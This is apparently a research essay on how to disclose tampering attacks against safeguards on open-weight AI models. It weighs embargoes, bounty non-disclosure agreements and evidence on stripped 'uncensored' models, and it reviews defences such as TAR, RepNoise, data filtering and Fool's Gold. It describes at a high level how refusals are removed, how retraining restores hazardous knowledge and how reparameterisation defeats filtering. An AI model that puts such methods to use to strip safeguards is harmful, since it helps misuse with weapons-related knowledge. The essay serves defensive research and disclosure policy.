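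Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes that pay for reports of jailbreaks producing answers that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may prevent them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to disclosure.

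Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw partly on their own experience. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Gleave says developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables. Both suspect that fear of lawsuits encourages silence, because a record that a developer knew of a risk could help someone prove negligence.

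Disclosure terms vary even within one company. Anthropic has a separate programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise for requiring no non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other affected developers. The ordinary vulnerability forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed at Anthropic and OpenAI also allow public disclosure, so the restrictions seem specific to the bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks.

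Barton-Cooper and Gleave want non-disclosure agreements to cover harmful outputs and exact prompts but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after either a fix or a set period. They would also let researchers inform governments and other developers. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company under a limited embargo and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

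The set period is the important part of this proposal for open weights. An agreement that lasted until the developer fixed the flaw would silence the researcher permanently, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. Researchers who already have the weights also have less need to sign an agreement. The developer of a closed model controls access to it and can require silence in return, but anyone can test a downloaded model without joining a programme. Researchers can therefore set a publication date and warn the developer without asking its permission to publish.

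In software, a fixed publication date already limits the damage that an unresponsive firm can do. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a side-channel attack, meaning one that infers private information from a system's outward behaviour, was disclosed to 28 language model providers in June 2025. By November, OpenAI, Mistral AI, xAI and Microsoft had deployed defences. Other providers declined to, and several never answered repeated messages. The paper came out after this five-month delay, which protected the customers of companies willing to act without letting the others hold up publication any longer.

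### The embargo dispute of 2026

In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to question whether embargoes worked. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, started the debate on the public oss-security mailing list with a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Researchers were using language models to find flaws and were sending his projects large numbers of reports. He wondered whether others could find the same flaws just as easily, in which case an embargo would keep nothing secret.

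Others on the list had seen signs of this. Lang (2026), from the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, wrote that "Embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. Bachmeyer (2026) advised maintainers to refuse embargoes for such flaws and fix them in public, because an attacker with a similar tool would not announce a discovery.

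Stanley added a practical reason. His projects allow embargoes of up to 90 days, but they were receiving so many private reports that accidents were breaking embargoes early. Public reports would also let more volunteers help with the fixes.

The kernel's developers adopted much of this argument. In May 2026 they added a rule to their documentation that anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". Their security team had seen several researchers find the same bugs, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, agreed that such bugs are not secret (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*). Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, told the list that the maintainers of three widely used programs for internet address servers seemed to have reached a similar view.

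The day after he opened the debate, Stanley also relayed the case for keeping embargoes. Some of his colleagues said new information took about six months to enter public language models, longer than his projects' longest embargo. Repeating someone else's search also takes time and money. Stanley decided to keep reminding his colleagues, for now, to use embargoes only where necessary.

Making reports public can also discourage people from reporting. In late May a contributor posting as ROI AI (2026), who had reported about a dozen flaws to one of Stanley's projects, said Stanley had not called any of them duplicates. He was disappointed that the project had made a serious one public, and wrote that he would not have reported it if he had known it would be published.

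Much of the case against embargoes depends on having a patch. Publicizing a software flaw helps maintainers fix it sooner, and users are safe once they install the fix. No fix will reach the copies of a model that people already have, so publicity can't speed one up. It would still warn other developers and correct a false claim of tamper resistance, but the main reason for publishing software flaws quickly doesn't apply.

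The evidence on rediscovery also applies to tampering attacks. If several people can find an attack within weeks, keeping it secret for long offers little protection and leaves developers trusting a broken safeguard. This suggests a short embargo, especially if the researcher found the attack with an AI system or by adjusting a well-known method. The chance of rediscovery is a weaker reason to publish attack code, since rediscovery by skilled people doesn't give novices a working program.

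Kernel developers have given up on secrecy for AI-found bugs, but they still want the code that triggers a bug kept out of public reports. Under their rule, people should report these bugs publicly without sharing this code, called the reproducer, because publishing it "could cause unintended harm". Maintainers can ask for it privately.

### A safeguard that fails three months before the next release

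In a hypothetical case, a university team finds that modest retraining restores hazardous biological knowledge in a popular open-weight model, although the developer claimed that its safeguard would withstand that much retraining. People have downloaded millions of copies. The developer plans to release a more capable successor in 90 days with the same safeguard.

| Day | Who hears | What the team sends | What the recipient can do |
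|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the safeguard's designers | The full method, results from repeated runs, the code by a secure channel, and the publication date | Repeat the attack and try it on the successor |
| 14 | CERT/CC and a government body that tests models | The finding and evidence, with code only if they agree to rerun the attack | Check the result and warn other developers planning to use the safeguard |
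| 30 | The main hosting site | The finding and the publication date | Prepare a notice and a policy on stripped copies |
| 53 | Companies with widely used products built on fine-tuned versions | A short summary | Test their own versions and add filters |
| 60 | The public | The finding, with evidence but no recipe or code | Stop relying on the safeguard and question the developer's plans |
| 90 | | | The developer's planned release of the successor |

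The team chooses 60 days, the shorter end of the range that Lent and colleagues recommend, because a 90-day embargo would end on the day the successor came out, too late for outside criticism to affect the decision. Publishing on day 60 gives customers, journalists and regulators a month to ask whether the developer has changed anything.

The order of disclosure depends on who needs the information and how much time they need to act on it. The developer needs the code because its staff have to run the attack on a model that only the company has. The host needs time to decide on a policy but doesn't need the method. The other companies hear only a week before the public because there may be dozens of them, and a summary sent to that many firms probably won't stay secret for long.

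The developer is unlikely to invent a better safeguard in three months. But it can postpone the successor model, release it first to vetted users while keeping the weights private, or remove the hazardous knowledge by retraining on filtered data, which would take much longer. If it releases the successor on time with the same safeguard, it can at least stop claiming that the safeguard resists tampering. If the developer doesn't reply, the team sends a second message after a week, asks CERT/CC to contact the developer on day 14, and publishes on day 60 regardless.

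The developer might instead ask the team to wait until day 120. The team should agree only if the developer postpones the successor's release by at least as long and names a new date. Otherwise the extra silence would help the launch without protecting anyone. The team should also refuse any non-disclosure agreement with no end date.

The team should publish its finding within days, ahead of the planned date, if another group publishes the attack or someone uploads a copy of the model with its safeguards removed in the same way. The same applies if the developer moves the launch to day 45, because a warning published after the launch could not influence it.

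During the embargo, which can last up to 60 days, people outside the small group of recipients will go on believing the developer's claim, and another company may copy the safeguard before CERT/CC warns that company. The team accepts these drawbacks because users of the existing model could do little with the news, whereas the developer could still avoid releasing a more dangerous model with the same weakness.

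The timetable sets no date for releasing the attack code, which would still work on every existing copy of the model, and on its successor if the developer changed nothing. If the developer replaces the safeguard in the successor, the code may be less useful against the new model, and the team can test that before deciding whether to release the code.

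## Would less skilled people get the method anyway?

The three positions on disclosure differ first on who would have the method without the paper, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Almost everyone accepts that experts can find most attacks unaided, so the disagreement is about novices and hobbyists. The only direct evidence on tamper-resistant safeguards comes from tests of protected models against simpler attacks. Counts of publicly posted models with their safeguards removed mostly reflect models with ordinary refusal training, and studies of software flaws and AI coding agents are relevant only by analogy.

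### Easier routes past the same safeguards

Nobody needs a new attack on a protected model if an older, easier one already works. In 2026, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* found that simple, public methods raised attack success rates from under 10 per cent to between 16 and 97 per cent on safeguards designed to survive retraining, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found similar weaknesses in tests of three models.

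A new attack helps less skilled people only to the extent that it works better than the simple methods they already have. If those methods succeed 97 per cent of the time, a better attack gives a hobbyist almost nothing, even if its code is released. But if they succeed only 16 per cent of the time, a new attack that succeeded 90 per cent of the time would add 74 percentage points. Researchers can measure this gain before they publish by running the simple methods on the same model.

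Both papers used safety benchmarks, which measure whether a model gives harmful answers, but the comparison also needs to measure how much knowledge the model has. After unlearning, a model may answer without refusing and still have little knowledge of the subject, so an attack that restores the missing knowledge could add a lot. The three models in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* were also small, with one to nine billion parameters, and a safeguard on a much larger model might hold up better or worse.

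### Who strips models and who downloads them

Most people who want a model without safeguards download a copy that somebody else has already modified instead of attacking one themselves. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested their safeguards had been removed. By September 2025 he had found 8,608 download pages from 1,303 accounts. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied 80.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19.2 per cent for unmodified models.

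Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads from these pages, or about 33,000 for each account, and five accounts served 60.6 per cent of them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, explains that bots, automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the figures, especially for small models. Downloads can also undercount users, because a company may download a model once and then run it for thousands of customers. Even if only one download in a hundred came from a new person, there would be about 430,000 downloaders, more than 300 for each publishing account. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models he found may have been made for fiction rather than stripped of their safeguards.

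*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, separates the people who remove safeguards from those who only repackage the result. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original stripped models on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. At least 1,055 accounts had produced an original and at least 1,011 had repackaged one. Only 24 per cent of the producers also repackaged models, and 61 per cent had published only one stripped model.

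The compressed copies are hard to remove. The account that made 936 of them is no longer on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models still circulate elsewhere.

For novices, then, what matters is whether anyone at all works out the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe note that sharing among attackers amplifies independent discovery, and a public model site makes sharing almost free. If n people try, and each has the same independent chance p of working out the attack without a paper, the chance that at least one succeeds is

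1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. If each person's chance is 1 in 10,000, that figure falls to about 10 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since one obstacle may stop everybody, but the example shows why less skilled people are much more likely to find a variation on a familiar attack than an attack that needs a rare idea.

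Someone nearly always manages to remove ordinary refusals from popular open-weight models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, reports that people have done this to large models within days of release. Withholding one more attack on refusal training would therefore keep very little from novices.

Safeguards that are harder to remove may be different. Sokhansanj found that Microsoft's Phi models made up 3.5 per cent of stripped models before March 2025 and 1.4 per cent afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suspects that Phi's specialised training makes its safeguards harder to remove. The evidence is thin, because lower demand for Phi would produce the same decline. If he is right, difficulty alone discourages many of the people who supply stripped models to everyone else, and publishing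 an attack with code would remove that difficulty.

### A published method and a one-command tool

Publication dates give a rough test of what a recipe and a tool each add. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi and colleagues, June 2024) showed that one pattern in a model's internal numbers largely controls whether it refuses, and that suppressing this pattern removes most refusals without retraining.

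People were already stripping safeguards from models before the paper came out. Sokhansanj dates the first acceleration to mid-2023, after Meta released Llama 2 and about a year before the paper. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024, just after the paper. The paper could have contributed, but several developers had also been releasing new models, and Sokhansanj links the jumps to those releases. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable models appeared. His monthly totals cannot separate the paper's effect from that of having more models to strip.

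The technique did spread. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models under the technique's usual label, up from about 600 in 2024. Researchers at a US terrorism research consortium told NPR that these models outnumbered those stripped of safeguards in other ways.

Until late 2025, according to 10a Labs, a person needed working knowledge of a model's internals to remove its safeguards. In November 2025, a developer who was not one of the paper's authors released free software that does it with a single command. 10a Labs found no models made with the software in October and 132 in November.

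| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the public | Published methods and scripts | The same, and a one-command tool |
| New stripped models a month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Accounts that had produced at least one, by the end | About 640 | At least 1,055 |

The number of producers could only rise over time, so the increase has to be compared with the earlier trend. About 415 producers joined in the four and a half months after the release, compared with some 130 expected at the earlier pace of about 29 a month. The tool also seems to have added to older methods without replacing them. It accounted for 55.5 per cent of November's new models, and the roughly 106 made in other ways were slightly more than the earlier monthly average.

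This is the best available evidence that a packaged attack reaches people whom a published method did not, but it has weaknesses. 10a Labs sorted the models with a single pass by a language model and did not check the results against human judgement, and 21 per cent of the originals carried no sign of the technique used. The earlier average also covers 22 months in which output may have been rising. Some producers were probably skilled people who had not bothered before.

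The tool came out 17 months after the paper, which gives a rough idea of how long a method can circulate before somebody makes it easy to use. The delay was shorter for people who could use the scripts available in the meantime.

The tool came too late to explain the growth in software built on stripped models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but growth sped up in mid-2025, months before the tool appeared. 10a Labs links the faster growth to a download service that installs a model with one command. Of the projects, 43 per cent mention this service. For people who build on stripped models, convenience seems to matter more than the number of models available.

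10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, about a quarter, as explicitly malicious. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found more than 11,000 stripped models and studied how criminal services use them. These totals overlap with the other counts, so they can't be added.

There is much less evidence about actual harm. NPR describes a cybercrime forum user who wanted an AI model's help with scam calls and another who recommended the one-command tool. The Combating Terrorism Center's article cites a record of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI assisted, but the record covers AI tools in general and doesn't show how many of the models had their safeguards removed. None of these sources shows whether the people involved would have managed with an ordinary chatbot.

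### What exploit code does in computer security

Software security has a much longer record of how attackers respond to publication. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots, which are decoy computers. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so almost any traffic reaching them is suspect. The researchers monitored 14 of them during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched the traffic to 328 software flaws chosen at random from a public catalogue.

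Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws. Arora and colleagues compared each flaw with itself over time and found that publishing it without a patch added about 0.11 attacks per computer per day, a small difference between two imprecise estimates. A simpler comparison of published and secret flaws gave an increase of 0.74. Releasing a patch for an already published flaw added about 0.17 attacks a day on average, because attackers could study the patch to learn what had been wrong.

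They also tested whether the availability of exploit code made a difference and found no significant effect. This result is weak evidence about the effect of withholding code from a paper, because they counted written explanations of how to use a flaw as exploit code. Their model also had a separate term for nearly every flaw that attackers used, which left the exploit-code term very little to explain.

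Their data on timing are more useful. When a flaw became public without a patch, the first attack came after 40 days on average. When a patch came out at the same time, it came after 16 days. The patch showed attackers how to exploit the flaw, and this extra detail appears to have cut the wait by more than half, but attacks still came when attackers had only the announcement.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, studied a larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their post for LSE Business Review. They compared flaws that researchers had immediately made public with flaws first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. Their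 earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found a slightly lower total after immediate disclosure.

Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure of a flaw brings attacks forward and spreads them more widely. They infer that it also hurries defenders, since attackers give up on a flaw once enough firms have protected themselves. Nothing similar limits attacks on an open-weight model already in circulation, because no patch reaches the copies, so only the first effect carries over. That effect was greater when many flaws were being reported at once, which suggests that attackers exploit overloaded defenders.

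Later work shows that published flaws rarely lead to attacks. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) found recorded attacks on 921, or 3.7 per cent, of the 25,159 flaws published over two years. Its system for predicting which flaws attackers will use treated demonstration code and ready-to-use attack tools as separate predictors, a distinction close to that between a research script and a maintained toolkit. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), much public exploit code is never used in attacks, and many attacks rely on unpublished code.

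Even where flaws with published code are attacked more often, the code may not be the cause. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found demonstration code for 43.8 per cent of code-injection flaws, which let an attacker run commands on someone else's system, but only 10.3 per cent of a common kind of memory-reading flaw. The kinds of flaw that most often have code tend to be easy to exploit and have serious consequences. Attackers would favour those flaws anyway, so a simple comparison of flaws with and without code overstates the code's effect.

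Records of attacks can also mistakenly count the publication of exploit code as an attack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) reports that 2,225 of the 5,620 entries it first counted as evidence of exploitation, 40 per cent, were only publications of exploit code. A study using the uncorrected data would have found a close link between published code and attacks because many of the recorded attacks were themselves publications of code. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers seemed to have used before disclosure fell from 458 to 86, out of 3,574.

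About 2 per cent of the exploited flaws had evidence of attacks before anyone announced them, which suggests that attackers seldom found flaws before they were announced. In the honeypot data, attacks came before publication in 37 of the 153 cases, almost a quarter, in which Arora and colleagues matched attacks to a flaw during an observation period. Public records miss attacks that nobody notices at the time, while the honeypot researchers may have matched some traffic to the wrong flaw, so the true share probably lies between the two. Neither figure shows how skilled the people who knew of the flaws early were.

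Criminal markets give the clearest sign that packaging matters. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined attack tools sold in one such market. Attackers had used 93 per cent of the critical flaws traded there and 62 per cent of the others, compared with 3.7 per cent of flaws in general. Tools that buyers discussed more were more likely to appear in real attacks. Some of the gap presumably arises because sellers chose flaws they expected customers to want. Sellers also have reasons to support their customers that a researcher posting free code does not.

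For a safeguard on an open-weight model, this literature supports the modest claim that publication brings attackers in sooner and that packaged tools are associated with heavier use. It doesn't show how much demonstration code adds once the method is public.

### Coding agents and withheld code

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct software with little supervision, can now do much of the work of turning a written method into a program. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system in which agents read papers on jailbreaks and produce working attacks from them. The agents took 28 minutes on average, and 82 per cent of the runs finished within an hour.

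The rebuilt attacks performed much like the originals. Their success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the largest shortfall was 16 points. Some papers had no usable code, so the agents worked from the text alone. For the others, the agents could also use the original code, so the overall results may overstate how well an agent can do with only a paper.

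Tampering attacks are probably harder to rebuild than jailbreaks. A jailbreak mostly involves sending text to a model, while each trial of a tampering attack can take hours of rented computing. Qi and colleagues, who are specialists, got different results when they wrote their own software for existing tampering attacks. An agent's version might be weaker than the original, and a novice would have trouble telling whether the program had failed or the safeguard had worked.

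Even so, withholding an attack's code is becoming less effective, because an AI agent that can write the code makes a novice more likely to succeed with only the published method. If agents handle tampering attacks nearly as well as jailbreaks, a team that publishes the full method but not its code may delay a hobbyist by only an afternoon. Publishing everything except the code would then be hard to defend on safety grounds.

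Withholding the method as well should still delay rediscovery, because the agent then has only the news that a safeguard fails. If the attack adapts a familiar technique, an agent told to try known families of techniques may find it again, much as Linux developers saw several people using AI tools report the same bug on the same day. An attack based on a new idea should take longer to find. But in software a crash confirms that a search has succeeded, whereas people without training in biology would find it harder to check whether an attack has restored a model's biological knowledge.

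Companies can train their agents to refuse to write attacks, and these refusals do get in people's way. But Owiredu-Ashley and Hugging Face's staff both got round them by using an open-weight model. A determined hobbyist can do the same, and some of the stripped models that 10a Labs counted are already used in coding tools.

A refusal therefore protects withheld code mainly while the best hosted agents are well ahead of the ones people can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that closed models' general lead is less than a year, which suggests that this protection is short-lived. It is also hard to refuse only harmful requests, because the software for retraining a model is much the same whether someone is adapting it for a hospital or stripping out its safeguards. A company that blocked all requests for such software would turn away many of its legitimate customers.

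## Has publishing attacks produced better safeguards?

People who publish attack code expect designers to learn from it and build stronger safeguards. Research on tamper-resistant safeguards goes back to at least 2023, and there has been enough of it since TAR appeared in August 2024 to test that expectation. Between then and October 2026, researchers proposed safeguards, broke them and proposed others, and most of them shared their software. The order of events suggests what each publication led to, but it can't show what would have happened if the attack code had stayed private.

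### The claim that TAR withstood 5,000 steps

Each step in retraining is a small adjustment of a model's weights, so the number of steps a safeguard withstands roughly measures how much work an attacker must do to break it. Before Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR in August 2024, safeguards failed after a handful of steps, and some researchers thought tamper resistance was impossible. Tamirisa's team tested TAR against 28 attacks, claimed it could resist as many as 5,000 steps, and concluded that tamper resistance was "a tractable problem".

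The team had also used attacks to improve the method. It chose many of the 28 attacks early on and added others when they broke an unfinished version of TAR. It suggested that designers could measure progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard survives. It also tested rival safeguards, including RepNoise from the same year, and reported that they did not withstand attack.

Much of the benefit that people credit to published attacks was therefore already available inside one laboratory. Designers who attack their own safeguards learn from each failure without disclosing the attack, but they try only the attacks that occur to them.

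### What five runs revealed

RepNoise, a method developed by Domenic Rosati and colleagues, trains a model until its internal representations of harmful questions and answers look like random noise. They reported that the model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that a more aggressive attack could defeat the safeguard.

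Qi and colleagues repeated the tests in December 2024 using the RepNoise team's own software, which had removed random variation between runs so that a given attack always produced the same result. They restored the variation and ran each attack five times. At two of the attack strengths, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as a model that had never had the safeguard. TAR failed the same test when the protected model's score on hazardous biology questions rose back above 60 per cent.

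Running an attack once is a poor test of a safeguard because attackers can keep trying. If an attack works three times in ten, a designer who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has about an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵).

Test scores also depended on how the questions were asked. The first TAR model scored close to chance in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's ordinary conversational format and read its full answers, it scored above 45 per cent without any retraining. Much of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to have removed was still there.

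After Qi's team had finished testing this first model, the TAR team independently released the corrected one in October 2024 and asked Qi's team to test it too. The corrected model no longer showed the jump in score. The correction came before Qi's team published its attack, so publication did not prompt it. Private contact between the teams was enough to keep the criticism up to date.

The corrected model's answers to harmless biology questions were even less fluent than those of the first TAR model, and it answered harmful requests on other subjects more often. On one set of these requests, the share it answered rose from 4.3 per cent before TAR to 18.8 per cent afterwards, possibly because the new training had weakened some of the original refusals.

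The most important result was that the safeguards had made knowledge harder to reach without removing it, so "unlearning" was a misleading name. Qi's team retrained both protected models on harmless material, and both largely recovered the abilities that the safeguards had suppressed. Retraining on unrelated material should not bring back information that a model has really lost.

Qi's team also worked out why TAR slowed some attacks and used that to identify where it was likely to be weak. They then tried a variation that the TAR team had not, and it succeeded much more consistently. Qi's team advised designers to state which attacks a safeguard is meant to resist, build attacks aimed at that particular safeguard, repeat them, and report the worst result prominently.

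### Leaving the knowledge out

If hidden knowledge keeps coming back, a developer can try to stop the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They flagged documents in the training text by searching for terms common in writing about hazardous biology. The simpler version of their filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training text. In the two-stage version, a small AI classifier selected which flagged documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

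"Deep Ignorance" reports that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats, a tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. It found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The team built its list of terms from a collection of biology papers whose owners share it only with people who register. Controlled access to sensitive material did not prevent defensive research in this case.

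O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a filtered model can still use hazardous documents that a user supplies, so an attack that combined such documents with retraining beat every defence they tested. They also noted that their models were smaller and weaker than leading ones, and that developers must apply the method before training starts rather than to a finished model.

Earlier attacks influenced this work. The team cited many papers, including one by Qi and colleagues, for the claim that outsiders could undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps. It left TAR out of its comparisons partly because other researchers had found that TAR struggled against retraining and damaged the model. For both purposes, a published finding that the safeguards had failed, and how badly, would have given the team the information it needed.

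### The same model written in different numbers

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the filtering result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model that lacks information will not necessarily be slow to learn it. Rosati is also the first author of RepNoise, one of the two safeguards that Qi's team broke.

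They prove the point with a model so small that it has one weight, a. The input x is either −1 or +1, the model's output is a·x, and the correct answer is x itself. At release a = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The error is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One retraining step of size 1 moves the weight to a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, and the model is now always right. It contained no information about the task at release and learned it completely in one step, because the input already supplied everything it needed. In a similar way, a language model trained only on harmless text may learn general science that makes a hazardous subject quick to pick up.

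Their second argument concerns parameterisation, the choice of weights used to represent a model. Different sets of weights can produce identical outputs but respond differently to change, much as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but adding 1 to the first number gives 18 in one case and 16 in the other. Two versions of a model that behave identically at release can therefore learn at different speeds. An attacker can choose the faster version, so any guarantee has to hold for the fastest version the attacker can reach.

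Rosati and colleagues tested this on the models O'Brien's team had put online. They retrained a filtered and an unfiltered model on hazardous biology questions for a few hundred steps, then repeated the retraining after rewriting each model in an equivalent form. The table gives average scores over three runs.

| Model | Form | Questions used in retraining | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
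| Filtered | As released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rewritten filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the questions used in retraining. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, even though its training text was unfiltered. Rosati's team calls the original resistance results "simply artifacts" of the chosen form.

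The results support a weaker conclusion. On new questions, which test whether a model has learned the subject or only memorised answers, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one. Three runs are too few to show whether that gap is real, since the filtered model's scores varied by about five points. The experiment was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original claim. Later in the paper, the team limits its conclusion to these runs and says filtering may still be useful.

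The challenge is still serious, because a safeguard offers little security if it works only when the attacker keeps the weights in their original form. O'Brien's team or others can now test filtered models in several equivalent forms and under longer attacks. Rosati's team could run its experiment only because O'Brien's team had published its models, just as Qi's team had relied on the public versions of TAR and RepNoise.

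### One set of attacks for many defences

By 2026 designers had proposed dozens of defences. Hossain and colleagues report that designers often claimed their safeguards could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers found that the best ones lasted only several hundred. They say they built *TamperBench* partly because claims about TAR and RepNoise had been overturned.

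One study tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five protected versions of the same Llama model. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general knowledge test, because a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities is little use to someone who wants to misuse it.

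Every model failed, with the worst attack on each producing a score above 0.74. TAR lowered the worst score on the Llama model by 0.12, but it also cut that model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In preliminary tests, two much larger models were as easy to tamper with as smaller ones from the same families.

Hossain's team then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Most made almost no difference against full-strength attacks. The shared software helped the team improve defences against a deliberately weakened attack. After the team adjusted a defence called Booster, the harmfulness score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but on another it fell only to 0.41. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, the harmfulness score was still at least 0.82 with every adjusted defence.

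*TamperBench* tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, not models that lack the knowledge to comply, so it cannot yet settle the dispute over filtering.

### A defence that deceives the attacker

*Fool's Gold*, published in August 2026 by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. The released model behaves normally and gives fluent but false answers only after such an attack.

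During training, the program simulates the removal of refusals and rewards the model for giving false answers when they are removed. Otherwise, it rewards the original refusals and ordinary helpful replies. Russinovich checked that the simulation was responsible by training a model to produce a harmless marker phrase. With the simulation, the marker appeared in 0.55 per cent of normal responses and 99.98 per cent of responses after a real attack. Without it, the marker appeared in 78 per cent of normal responses and 0.14 per cent of responses after an attack.

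Eight models received the full defence. One failed his criteria because only 20 per cent of its answers after an attack had a fatal flaw. The others varied widely in how well they resisted attack. Repeated questioning recovered few usable procedures from the most resistant model, but it worked for 62.5 per cent of the tested requests on another.

An AI model judged whether the answers had fatal flaws. An expert checked a sample and confirmed 86 per cent of the flaws the model had found, but also found many it had missed. Correcting for the expert's judgements roughly halved the estimated benefit of the defence.

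Deception usually works best on people who don't expect it, so the method has to still work after it is published. Russinovich tested it against attackers who knew about it. He tried five other ways of removing refusals and searched for a feature inside the model that an attacker could delete to stop the false answers, but none of these attempts disabled the defence. A detector trained on labelled examples could identify flawed answers quite well, but it could not supply the correct details.

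Further retraining on harmless material also gave a misleading impression of success. The model's answers became vaguer, so the share with fatal flaws fell from 83 to 42 per cent, but the share of critical details that were correct stayed at about 16 per cent.

The defence weakened much more when Russinovich retrained the protected model with hazardous answers from another source. The share of correct details rose from 16 to 38 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for an unprotected model after an attack. The defence is also useful only for a model's first release, because attackers can instead use any unprotected version that is already public.

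Publishing the method does little to change these weaknesses, since both depend on what else the attacker has. It may even strengthen the defence, because an attacker who has heard of it has a reason to distrust any stripped model, though Russinovich did not measure this. Keeping the method secret would also be hard to justify. Many people download models that others have stripped, some for innocent purposes, and they too would get confident falsehoods. Russinovich found that 6.9 per cent of the protected models' outputs could make a procedure more dangerous, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from unprotected models. He concludes that a developer would have to warn users, and the warning would reach attackers too.

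Russinovich released the training software but withheld the protected models and the false answers used to train them. The false answers can contain parts of real procedures. Other researchers can build their own version, but they cannot rerun his tests on the same models. Outsiders discovered the problems with TAR by rerunning its tests on TAR's own models.

### What the published attacks changed

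The clearest gain has been in testing. *Fool's Gold* cites Qi's team as a reason for building a new attack against each protected model before measuring the defence, and *TamperBench* reports the worst result on each model alongside the average. The advice to repeat attacks and design them for each safeguard takes only a few sentences to explain. Qi's team could have supported it with the scores from five runs and a general account of what varied, without publishing the code.

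A shared benchmark needs working attacks, so the case for publishing code is stronger here. But the benchmark's owners can download most protected models, run the attacks themselves and publish only the scores. Outsiders would then find it harder to contribute new attacks or catch mistakes in the software. These losses matter because Qi's team showed that two implementations of the same attack can give different results. Sharing the code with a group of vetted users could limit the losses.

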